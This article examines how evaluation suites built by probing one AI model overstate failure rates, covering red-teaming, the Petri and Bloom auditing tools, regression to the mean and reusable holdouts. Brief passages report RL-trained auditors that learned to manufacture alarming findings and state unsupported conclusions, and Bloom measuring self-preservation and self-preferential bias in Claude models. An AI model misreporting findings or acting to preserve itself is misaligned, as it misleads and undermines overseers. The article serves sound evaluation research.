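# Adaptive overfitting of AI evaluations built by probing one model

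## How a test suite is built by probing one model

Developers and outside researchers test AI models by giving them a set of prompts and counting the bad responses. To build many of these sets, someone questions a single model repeatedly, moves towards the topics where it makes mistakes, and keeps the prompts it got wrong. This can cause adaptive overfitting, in which the prompts fit that model's weaknesses and also its chance mistakes. The share of these prompts that the model fails may be far from the share it would fail in ordinary use, and another model's score on them is hard to interpret. Statisticians know a closely related problem, in which researchers reuse one test set to choose between many models and end up fitting their choices to the quirks of that set.

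### What an evaluation estimates

An evaluation starts from an *input distribution* D, the stated population of prompts or situations that the evaluator cares about. It also needs a model M and an *answer key* g, the reference answer or grading rule that decides whether a response counts as a failure. What the evaluator wants to know is the *population failure rate*, the chance that the model fails on an item drawn at random from D:

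p = Pr[g(x, M(x)) = fail], with x drawn from D.

If the evaluator draws n items at random from D, without regard to how M answers them, the share that M fails is an unbiased estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 5% and a thousand items, that is about 0.7 percentage points. The formula requires both a random draw and a stated D. For example, "How often does this assistant give bad medical advice?" has no answer until the evaluator decides whose questions count and in what proportions.

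A search chooses questions based on earlier answers instead of drawing them at random. For example, a teacher wants to know how well a pupil has learned the times table up to twelve times twelve, which has 144 products. The pupil would get 18 of them wrong, a population failure rate of 12.5%, but the teacher does not know this. The teacher asks a few products, notices trouble with the sevens and eights, asks more of those, and writes every missed product on a card until the card holds fifteen.

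The *source model* is the model whose answers decide which items enter the test. The *suite* is the fixed set of items left after a search or filter, and the *suite failure rate* is the share of those items that a model fails. A search is *adaptive* if it uses earlier answers to choose which items to try next. If the source model takes the suite again, it may get a few items right, and the share it fails on this second pass is the *rerun rate*. Neither rate is the model's failure rate on the full pool of items, which can't be worked out from the suite alone. A careful evaluator would therefore set aside a *holdout* before the search, which is a random sample of items kept out of the search and used only to check what it found.

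### How one model's answers get into a suite

The simplest method is to filter a large pool of items by running the source model on all of them and keeping the ones it fails. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the pool. It produced half a million conversation-opening questions from a short generic prompt, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model replied to them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot failed on 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. That rate is valid for questions that this model writes from this prompt, but it may not hold for the questions users ask.

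Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the question writer on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new offensive reply. In the version with the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies. In that version, 78% of all the questions contained the same word, because the question writer had settled on one pattern that worked. The chatbot and the classifier had not changed, so the rise from 3.7% to over 40% came from the new questions.

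People can also do the searching. In one common design, a writer types a question, sees the model's reply immediately, and rewords the question until the model gets it wrong. In human red-teaming, which is less structured, testers hold whole conversations with a model and try to draw out any harmful behaviour. Human and automated searches produce different questions. Perez and colleagues compared their model-generated questions with opening questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. They found that 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the generic prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. The contents of a suite therefore depend on the searcher's habits as well as the model's weaknesses.

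Other test items come from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside static evaluations and adversarial auditing. When a developer turns conversations flagged by a monitor or a user into tests, the deployed model becomes the source model for those tests. Their prompts are real, which is an advantage over invented ones, but the tests draw only on flagged conversations, so they miss failures that nobody noticed.

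Automated auditors now do much of this work. An auditor is a language model that plays the user, talks to the model under test (the target) and adjusts its approach based on the replies. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's auditor can roll a conversation back and try a different line, or write the opening words of the target's reply.

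Pressure on an auditor to find something can make its findings unreliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded auditors for each investigation separately, based on either how concerning the result looked or whether the auditor detected a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, though Rosu and Wang still had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare.

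### Bloom, stage by stage

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic. In the paper *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend Petri for discovering that a behaviour exists and Bloom for measuring how widespread it is. The researcher supplies a *seed*, a configuration file that describes the behaviour, can include example transcripts, and specifies the model for each stage and settings such as conversation length. Bloom then runs in four stages.

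1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples and writes an account of the behaviour, how it comes about and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user, the standing instructions for the target and any tools it can call.
3. **Rollout.** An agent plays out each scenario with the target, simulating both the user and the results of tool calls. It continues until it has elicited the behaviour or reached the turn limit.
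4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. For the published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, generating three sets of 100 rollouts for each model on each behaviour.

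Bloom's default procedure keeps every rollout in the denominator, whether or not the target misbehaved, which makes it a better instrument than the teacher's card. But its scenarios are designed to elicit the behaviour, so the rate applies only to scenarios of that kind. For example, Anthropic reports an elicitation rate of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.1 on self-preservation. That rate describes simulated situations built around shutdown or replacement, not the model's ordinary conversations.

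The target's answers can still shape the test, most visibly during the rollout. Gupta and colleagues describe Bloom as running scenarios without steering, unlike Petri with its rollbacks, but they also note that the rollout agent adapts to the target's responses. Two targets given the same scenario will therefore get different conversations. Because the agent starts afresh with each target under the same turn limit, this amounts to a small *per-model search*, meaning a new search against each model with the same method and budget. Its results need not carry over to the next model. The stopping rule also adds some noise. In one experiment with a limit of 25 turns, the agent declared success prematurely and ended the conversation in 45% of runs.

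Example transcripts are a less obvious way for one model to influence a test suite, since some model had to produce them. In a case study of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally, Gupta and colleagues seeded Bloom with four transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4 and tested four Claude models. Adding one example raised the measured rate of bias, and adding more similar examples had little further effect. Bloom then ranked the four models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker confirmation than two independent methods would give, because the examples copied the earlier evaluation's format.

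The researcher's own revisions can also make a test suite depend on one model. Before any large run, the recommended workflow is to generate a few sample evaluations, read them, and revise the settings and prompts until the samples capture the intended behaviour. If the researcher only repairs implausible details, this adds little dependence on the target. But a researcher who tries drafts on a single model and keeps rewriting until the behaviour appears has carried out an adaptive search by hand, with that model as the source model. The finished seed may look the same in both cases.

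Transcripts can also be selected after the model has responded. From 150 rollouts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gupta and colleagues removed the transcripts that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or showing awareness of the test. The elicitation rate rose slightly because the behaviour tended not to appear in the removed transcripts. There are good reasons to discard an unrealistic test, but the filtered rate measures something slightly different, so readers need both figures.

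Gupta and colleagues advise researchers always to cite Bloom's metrics together with the seed. Without the seed, an elicitation rate has no stated input distribution. When they asked different models to write 100 political questions each, GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 tended to write questions with a Democratic slant. The model that conducts the conversations also affected the results. For one planted quirk, an assistant that grows more and more peppy, the scores of the altered and normal models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the rollout agent, and by about 6 points with other agents. However, the seed records only the final configuration, not the drafts that the researcher dropped or the models that answered them.

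### Changes to Bloom and Petri in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic released a third version of Petri, integrated Bloom with it and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. The new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the target uses in deployment, which should make the tests harder for the target to recognise.

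The original Bloom wrote new scenarios on each run, even from the same seed, and offered fixed prompts only for single-turn tests. In the rebuilt version, which Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* describes, the ideation stage saves each scenario as a readable file. The researcher deletes unrealistic scenarios, edits others, adds some by hand, and can then keep the set for later use. The documentation puts this review before the evaluation, so a researcher who follows the order edits without having seen the target's answers. If a researcher instead prunes the scenarios after seeing how one model responded, that model's results shape the test for every model evaluated afterwards. Conversations can still differ between targets that get the same scenario, because the auditor responds to each target as it goes, by default for up to 15 turns and with rollback and prewritten replies switched off.

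Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lets researchers run each scenario several times and combine the scores by their mean, which is the default, or by their maximum, among other options. This choice affects what a reported rate means. If a scenario has a 10% chance of drawing out the behaviour in a single conversation, the chance that at least one of five runs shows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Petri still relies largely on scenarios that people write, and the recommended method for writing them depends on particular models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the library to 181 scenarios, advises scenario writers to try drafts on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts. It suggests including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they misbehave more readily and so show whether a scenario can elicit misbehavior at all. This is a sensible way to find failures, but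 it also means that a handful of models, some of them out of date, influence which scenarios are kept.

### Three claims a suite may support

People cite such suites to support three different claims: that a failure exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, and that one model fails more than another.

One correctly graded transcript is enough to show that a model can produce a behavior, no matter how many attempts came before it or how the searcher chose them. A search that finds no such transcript does not prove that the model never produces the behavior. Perez and colleagues warn against treating their method as a way to find every failure, and regard an empty search as evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases it tried.

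To estimate how often a model shows a behaviour, evaluators need to define a distribution of inputs and a way to relate the suite's results to it, because a suite chosen for its failures will usually overstate the rate. Anthropic cautions that Petri's absolute scores depend on the proportion of scenarios that could plausibly elicit the behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Running all 181 scenarios with two auditors and three judges yields 1,086 scores per model, which narrows the error bars but does not make the mix of scenarios more like real use.

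Anthropic considers the scores more meaningful for comparing models, and using the same scenarios for each model does remove one source of difference. Whoever runs the comparison still has to argue that the items aren't biased against one of the models, which is hardest when one of them was the source model. A ranking can also depend on the settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four models on self-preferential bias and used Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, to check whether the ranking held across settings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator model's reasoning effort, too low to rule out chance with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 changed with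 the evaluator's reasoning effort.

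## Why a suite of found failures overstates the failure rate

The teacher in the times-table example writes 7 × 8 on the card after one wrong answer, but can't tell from that answer whether most pupils find it hard, this pupil learned it wrongly, or this pupil slipped. A suite of failures found on one AI model mixes the same three causes without distinguishing them, and all three raise the suite's failure rate.

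### Shared difficulty, model-specific weakness and chance

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. Let q(x) be the chance that the source model fails on prompt x. It has three terms:

q(x) = p + d(x) + w(x)

Here p is the model's population failure rate. *Shared difficulty*, d(x), is how much more often models in general fail on x than on the average prompt. *Model-specific weakness*, w(x), is how much more often this model fails on x than its overall rate and the prompt's shared difficulty would predict. *Chance* enters when the model answers, because a single answer either fails or does not, even if q(x) is 0.3.

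*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a version of this split with extra terms for the judge, for benchmarks scored by an AI judge. Anand notes that with only one run of each combination of system, item and judge, nobody can separate the interaction between them from random noise, and so collected three runs of each. A suite built from one failure per prompt has the same problem, because a single recorded failure could be either a slip or a lasting weakness.

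### Regression to the mean

Keeping only the failures favours prompts that are hard for models in general, prompts on which the source model is especially weak, and prompts it failed by chance. When the model is run on the suite again, the difficulty and weakness remain but the bad luck doesn't carry over, so it tends to fail fewer items than it did the first time.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Cases selected for an extreme result that depends partly on chance tend to give a less extreme result the next time, even if nothing about them has changed. A developer who reruns a failure suite on an unchanged model will usually see an apparent improvement.

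The size of the effect is easy to work out when an evaluator tries every prompt in a large pool once. Prompt x then enters the suite with probability q(x), and the expected rerun rate is

E[q²] / E[q] = p + Var(q) / p

where E and Var are the average and the variance over the input distribution. A variance can't be negative, so the expected rerun rate is never below p. It equals p only if the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt. For a second model, with failure chances r(x) and population failure rate p₂, the expected failure rate on the same suite is p₂ + Cov(q, r) / p. The covariance is large when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

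### A worked example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts that represent the input distribution. The source model fails half the time on 200 of them (the weak prompts) and 1% of the time on the other 9,800. The evaluator runs the model once on each prompt and keeps the prompts it fails.

| | Prompts | Chance of failure | Failures found in one pass | Failures again on a rerun |
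|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Other prompts | 9,800 | 1% | 98 | 1 |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 1.98% | 198 | 51 |

The suite failure rate on the first pass is 100% because the suite contains only prompts the model failed on that pass. On the second pass, the model fails about 51 of the 198 prompts, a rerun rate of 26%, because it handles nearly half of them well 99 times out of 100. The rerun rate is still 13 times the model's population failure rate of 1.98%, so a developer who used it as a corrected figure would overstate how often the model fails.

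Suppose a second model has the same population failure rate and also has 200 weak prompts, 100 of which it shares with the source model. It fails about 27 of the 198 items, or 14%. The two models are equally safe, but the second looks about twice as safe when its 14% is compared with the source model's 26%, and seven times as safe when compared with the original 100%. If the evaluator had built the suite from the second model's failures, the source model would have scored 14% and looked safer.

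The drop in the failure rate from 100% to 26% comes from chance. The drop from 26% to 14% comes from weaknesses in the source model that the second model doesn't share. The remaining gap, from 14% to 1.98%, comes from difficulty that the two models share.

The rates also depend on how the evaluator searches. The next table compares four search rules on the same two models, each with a population failure rate of 1.98%.

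| Rule for entering the suite | Prompts in the suite | Source model's rerun rate | Second model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure on a single try | 198 | 26% | 14% |
| At least one failure in five tries | 674 | 15% | 8% |
| A failure on both of two tries | 51 | 49% | 25% |
| A failure on a single try, trying all the weak prompts but only a tenth of the others | 110 | 46% | 23% |

When an evaluator tries each prompt five times, about 480 of the 674 items collected are prompts on which the model nearly always does well but happened to fail by chance. Requiring two failures out of two removes almost all of these. This makes the suite more repeatable but moves the rerun rate further from the population failure rate. The last row simulates an adaptive search, in which the evaluator knows roughly where the weak prompts are and tests mostly those.

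Under every rule, the second model appears to fail about half as often as the source model. Trying each prompt repeatedly filters out chance failures, but the second model keeps an advantage because the evaluator searched for failures only in the source model. An evaluator who knows how likely each prompt was to enter the suite can correct for some of this bias by weighting the prompts.

### How much of a failure is chance in real models

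The mix of prompts in the example is invented. For real models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance in a model's results into data variance, which exists because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance, which exists because the model gives different answers to the same question. If s is the data variance's share of the total, the rerun rate is p + s(1 − p). In the example, s is only 24%, which is why the rerun rate is so low.

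Wang found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which has most of its weight near 0 and 1, fits the spread of per-question accuracies well. For this distribution, s is one half whatever the value of p. A model that fails 10% of a benchmark would then fail again on 55% of the questions it got wrong, and one that fails 2% would fail again on 51%. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so applying these recurrence rates to rare misbehaviour is an extrapolation.

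Wang also compared models in pairs, question by question. This cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally, so the remaining variation comes from each model's specific weaknesses and from chance. Chance was usually the larger source. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from chance. The balance also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, chance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions dominated at 0.2. A rerun rate therefore describes a model at the settings used to measure it.

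A benchmark's total score can look steady while results on individual items change a good deal between runs. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) describes four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 questions that involve operating a scientific simulator. The overall score had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across runs. The model was right every time on only 42 questions, wrong every time on 40, and right in some runs and wrong in others on the remaining 118. A failure suite taken from any one run would contain those 40 questions plus whichever of the 118 the model got wrong in that run.

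Even closely related models also have different weaknesses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They compared each pair of models on three benchmarks and called a difference reliable if it was statistically significant and changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. Between 12% and 24% of the questions showed a reliable difference, and in every comparison the newer model was better on some questions and worse on others.

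Xu and Wu then imitated an ordinary evaluation by picking one answer per question from each model. Across all the comparisons, one model was right and the other wrong 396 times. Only 207 of these cases (52%) matched a reliable difference between the models, while 18 went in the opposite direction to one and the rest involved questions with no established difference. In a suite built from one-off disagreements between these models, only about half of the items would therefore reflect a reliable difference. The proportion may differ on other benchmarks, since Xu and Wu deliberately chose ones with many questions that the models got right only some of the time.

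Chance can also play a small part, as it does in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. All of the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this check and went on to human review.

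On the finished exam, four of the models used in the check scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). They therefore still failed 92% to 97% of questions that had been selected for failure, although reviewers had refined the wording of some questions after the check. This is far above the 26% in the worked example, mainly because the experts had set out to write very hard questions and a model can rarely guess an exact answer. Requiring several models to fail also favours questions that are hard for all of them over questions that exploit one model's quirks. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design", attribute the correct answers to noise in the models' output, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

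### A held-out test on SkillsBench

An evaluator can measure regression to the mean directly by selecting cases on some trials and scoring them on others. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) applies this method to SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents on each task with and without relevant "skills", which are folders of instructions and reference material that an agent can load when needed. On average the skills helped, but the agent did worse with them in 169 of the 1,421 combinations of agent setup and task analysed. Other researchers had begun to use such results to decide when to switch skills off.

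Each combination had at most three runs with skills and three without, so a single unlucky run could produce a large apparent loss. Zhang and Long held out one run of each kind from each of the 1,202 combinations that had at least two of each. They selected combinations using the remaining runs, checked them on the held-out runs, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

They first selected combinations in which the agent had scored at least 0.8 without skills. On the runs used for selection, adding skills appeared to lower the score by 16.1 percentage points. On the held-out runs, the loss was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. The combinations had qualified partly because the agent was lucky on the runs without skills, and that luck did not recur on the held-out runs. The same effect occurs in a failure suite, which selects on failure instead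 of success.

They also selected the combinations in which skills appeared to do harm. The average loss was 56.2 points on the selection runs and 9.9 points on the held-out runs, with an interval from 2.7 to 16.8. Most of the apparent harm disappeared, but the remaining loss is clearly different from zero, so noise alone does not explain it. Zhang and Long point out that the group mixes combinations with different effects, and that a temporary fault affecting several runs at once could look like harm from the skills. The ratio of the two losses, 18%, therefore does not measure how much of the harm was real.

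In the same data, selecting and scoring on the same runs inflated a policy's apparent advantage. Zhang and Long tested a policy of loading skills only if the agent had scored below 0.8 without them. When they replayed the recorded runs, the policy beat always loading skills by 2.9 points. When they shuffled the labels marking which runs had used skills, which removed any real effect, the advantage rose to 4.5 points. On held-out runs it was 0.1 points, well within the noise.

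They explain the false gain with the example of an agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without skills. It passes three runs in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). When it does, the policy skips the skills and records a score of 100% instead of the true 70%, so luck alone adds about 10 points on average.

Fresh trials remove the luck of the original trials from the estimate, but not the bias from choosing problems based on one model's weaknesses. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a benchmark whose harder tier has five families of problems. The researchers had tried three sample problems from each candidate family on Anthropic's Sonnet 5. They kept a family if the model missed at least two of the three by more than 1% and at least one by more than 5%. For the evaluation, they generated new problems with different numbers, so Sonnet 5's luck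 on the samples could not carry over. But the families were still ones Sonnet 5 had done badly on, so the researchers limit their results to those five.

### Bowman's argument about zero scores

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) considers test sets whose writers work against a particular model and keep only the questions it gets wrong. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to make a test set on which it scores zero. That score doesn't distinguish a very good model from a very poor one. Models that closely resemble the original should also do badly on the set, whatever their ability.

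Bowman extends the argument to people. In many language tasks, some of the answer key reflects majority opinion, and even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority. That person would score 0% on a test set made only of those disagreements. Plain mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", and treats whether the sets can rank models as a largely separate question. Bowman had already found papers that cited low scores on one of these sets as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how its makers had collected the questions.

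The argument needs some adjustment for models that sample their answers, because such a model is sure to score zero only on the pass that selected the questions, or on questions it always gets wrong. Otherwise regression to the mean raises the score a little, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. The absolute score is still unreliable, because the size of the increase depends on how much luck went into the selection.

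Calling high scores "meaningless" is also a little too strong. Selecting for failure normally lowers a model's score, so a high score on such a suite suggests that the model also does well on the wider pool of questions. In the worked example, the second model passes 86% of the suite and 98% of the full pool. The exception would be a model that tends to fail the questions the source model passes and pass the ones it fails, which would make the covariance negative.

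*ZeroBench* is a real example that comes close to Bowman's case. It filtered a set of questions about images until the leading models of the time scored 0%. On the project page, however, the best model gets 24.3% of the subquestions right. These are easier than the main questions, but they show that the models had some of the relevant ability even when their main score was zero. Within about a year, the best results on the main questions had reached 19% answered correctly at least once in five tries, but only 6% answered correctly all five times. So models were inconsistent on most of the questions they could get right.

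### How SimpleQA's scores were misread

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote them. Trainers looked at four answers from OpenAI models to each draft question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from GPT-4 models with various release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one of these models with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

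This is a milder filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because a question could enter the set even if three of the four answers were right. It still selects for hard questions. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a question would pass the filter 34% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would pass 94% of the time, and a question the models always got right would never pass. The trainers were also trying to write challenging questions, so even their unfiltered drafts would not have resembled the questions people ordinarily ask.

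GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly, and o1-preview, the best model tested, answered 42.7%. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, reported the scores on 30 October and published a correction two days later. Its author apologised for misunderstanding the method and giving a misleading interpretation. The corrected article explains that the percentages describe performance on particularly difficult questions, not a general ability to answer factual questions.

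OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), mentions the filter only in a list of criteria for the questions, and describes it differently from the paper. It says that most questions had to draw a false answer from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Someone who read only the announcement would get a different idea of which models shaped the set and how strictly the rule applied.

To check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, and they concluded that SimpleQA is probably challenging for leading models generally. The result is good evidence of shared difficulty, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's failure rate came from weaknesses specific to that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36.1% of the questions wrong, against 60.8% for GPT-4o. This gap resembles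 the second model's advantage in the worked example, but much of it may come from Claude's greater caution, since Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. To separate the effect of caution from the effect of writing the questions against GPT-4o, we would need a matching set that trainers had written against Claude.

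## What reusable holdouts guarantee under adaptive queries

Zhang and Long exposed a false gain on SkillsBench by scoring on runs that were not used in the selection. A holdout gives this protection only once, because if a researcher changes course in response to a holdout score, the next score depends partly on the same data used to check it. Since 2014, theoretical computer scientists have worked out how many times someone can reuse a holdout before its scores become unreliable, and how to increase that number. In their setting the test items stay fixed and the models change, so the results apply to a search over prompts only with some care.

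### The statistical-query model

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes an exchange between two parties. The *mechanism* is a procedure that holds a sample S of n items drawn independently from an input distribution D. The *analyst* wants to learn about D but can't see S.

The analyst asks a *statistical query*, which is a function φ that assigns each possible item a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the average of φ over the distribution D, written D[φ]. The mechanism has no access to D either, so it has to compute its answer from the sample. The analyst sees each answer before choosing the next query, and asks k queries in all. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all k answers are within a tolerance α of the correct values.

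A model's accuracy is a statistical query, with φ equal to 1 on items the model gets right and 0 on the others. A competition leaderboard is therefore a mechanism that answers one query per submission. Statistical queries can also express much more than accuracy. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) notes that researchers can rewrite almost all natural machine-learning algorithms as a series of statistical queries.

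The guarantee has to hold for every analyst, including one who is trying to make the mechanism fail. This standard is strict, but it means nobody has to model how researchers choose their next experiment.

### Queries fixed in advance

The obvious answer to a query is the average of φ over the sample. If the analyst chose φ without any knowledge of the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

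Pr(the sample average is off by more than α) ≤ 2 exp(−2α²n).

For k such queries, the *union bound* applies: the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, or 2k exp(−2α²n). Setting this equal to a chosen risk β and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

The error bound grows slowly with the number of queries, which appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 items and a 5% risk of any failure, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one query, 2.3 points for 1,000 queries and 3.0 points for a million.

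The proof's first step fails when queries depend on earlier answers. Hoeffding's inequality requires φ to be independent of the sample, but an analyst who has seen some answers can choose φ using information about the sample. A repaired proof would need a union bound over every query the analyst might have asked if the answers had been different. The number of possible histories multiplies with each answer, so its logarithm, which determines the required sample size, grows in proportion to k instead of log k.

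### The majority-vote attack

A simple attack shows the problem is real, not just a gap in the proof. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no items whose correct answers are coin flips, so no method can truly beat 50%. The analyst submits 1,000 guessers that each answer every item at random, and sees their scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around 50%.

The analyst then reverses all the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%, so every guesser now scores at least 50%, and the average is 50.4%. The analyst combines the guessers by majority vote. On a typical item, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The excess of about 4 votes over half is a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes the majority right on about 60% of the items. On new items, the guessers do no better than chance, and the vote is right 50% of the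 time.

| Random guessers | Majority vote on the reused items | Majority vote on new items | 95% error bound for the same number of guessers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% | 2.5 points |

The scores of the 1,000 guessers are all reliable because the analyst wrote the guessers before seeing any results. The score of the 1,001st query, the vote, is misleading because the analyst built the vote from the earlier scores. The analyst could choose which guessers to reverse in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so a valid union bound has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. That bound allows an error of 19 points, and the attack produces about half of that.

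In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a weaker version in which the analyst discards the below-chance guessers instead of reversing them. They prove that the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of guessers and n is the number of items. In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) gives this version's reported score as 55% when there are a tenth as many guessers as items, and 67% when there are as many guessers as items.

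Rounding the scores slightly does not prevent the attack. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places, but the attack works even if scores are accurate only to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for a leaderboard with n = 4,000 items.

The amount of overfitting depends on how much the answers reveal about the sample, and the number of queries is only a rough guide to this. Smith gives an extreme example with two queries. The analyst designs the first so that the last digits of its exact average encode the entire sample. The second assigns 1 to the items in the sample and 0 to everything else, so its sample average is 1, although its population average may be close to 0.

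Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) report in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answering k adaptive queries to within an error of α with exact sample averages requires a sample of order k/α², even if the analyst can ask only yes-or-no questions about each item. The traditional remedy, using a fresh part of the data for each query, needs about as much data. Dividing 10,000 items among the attack's 1,001 queries would leave about ten items for each.

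### How noise reduces the cost to √k

Dwork and colleagues found a better remedy in research on privacy. Call two samples neighbours if they differ in a single item. A randomised procedure A is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, replacing one item raises the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. Differential privacy was originally designed to let people publish statistics about a database without revealing whether any particular person was in it.

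The same property limits overfitting. Suppose the analyst settles on a query φ after seeing many private answers. If one item x in the sample had been swapped for a fresh item before the first query, φ would be independent of x, so its expected value on x would equal its expected value on a random item. Privacy means that the swap would barely have changed the probability of the analyst arriving at any particular φ. Without the swap, therefore, the expected value of φ on x is higher than on a random item by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The same bound holds for every item in the sample.

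Specialists already knew this result about averages. Dwork and colleagues proved the stronger result that a large error is very unlikely in any single run. They needed this to guarantee the accuracy of many answers at once.

Differential privacy has two further properties that ordinary measures of stability lack. First, anything the analyst computes from private answers is also private, including the choice of the next query, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the analyst chooses queries. Second, if each of k answers has a small privacy loss ε, the total loss is only about ε√k, apart from a logarithmic factor, even when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

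These properties lead to the √k cost in a few steps, if we ignore constants and logarithms:

1. Changing one item changes a sample average by at most 1/n.
2. If the mechanism adds random noise with standard deviation σ to an average, the privacy loss is about 1/(nσ).
3. After k answers, the total loss is about √k/(nσ), and this is also roughly how far the analyst can overfit.
4. Each answer is also wrong by about σ because of the noise. More noise means less overfitting but less accurate answers, and the two errors are equal when σ = k^(1/4)/√n.
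5. To keep this error below α, the mechanism needs n to be about √k/α².

The first version of the theorem, from Dwork and colleagues, needed on the order of √k/α^2.5 data points, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/α². They proved a *transfer theorem*, under which answers that are accurate for the sample are also accurate for the population if the mechanism is sufficiently private. The proof considers many runs of the whole exchange on separate samples, with a monitor that uses the true distribution to select the worst answer from all the runs. Because the monitor only processes private answers, its choice is private too. The argument about averages then limits the error of even the worst answer.

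In the majority-vote attack, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each guesser's score would cut the false gain from 10 points to about 2.4. The noise is four times as large as the real differences between the guessers, so the analyst often reverses the wrong ones. The analyst could average the noise away by submitting the same guesser repeatedly, but each repeat counts as another query.

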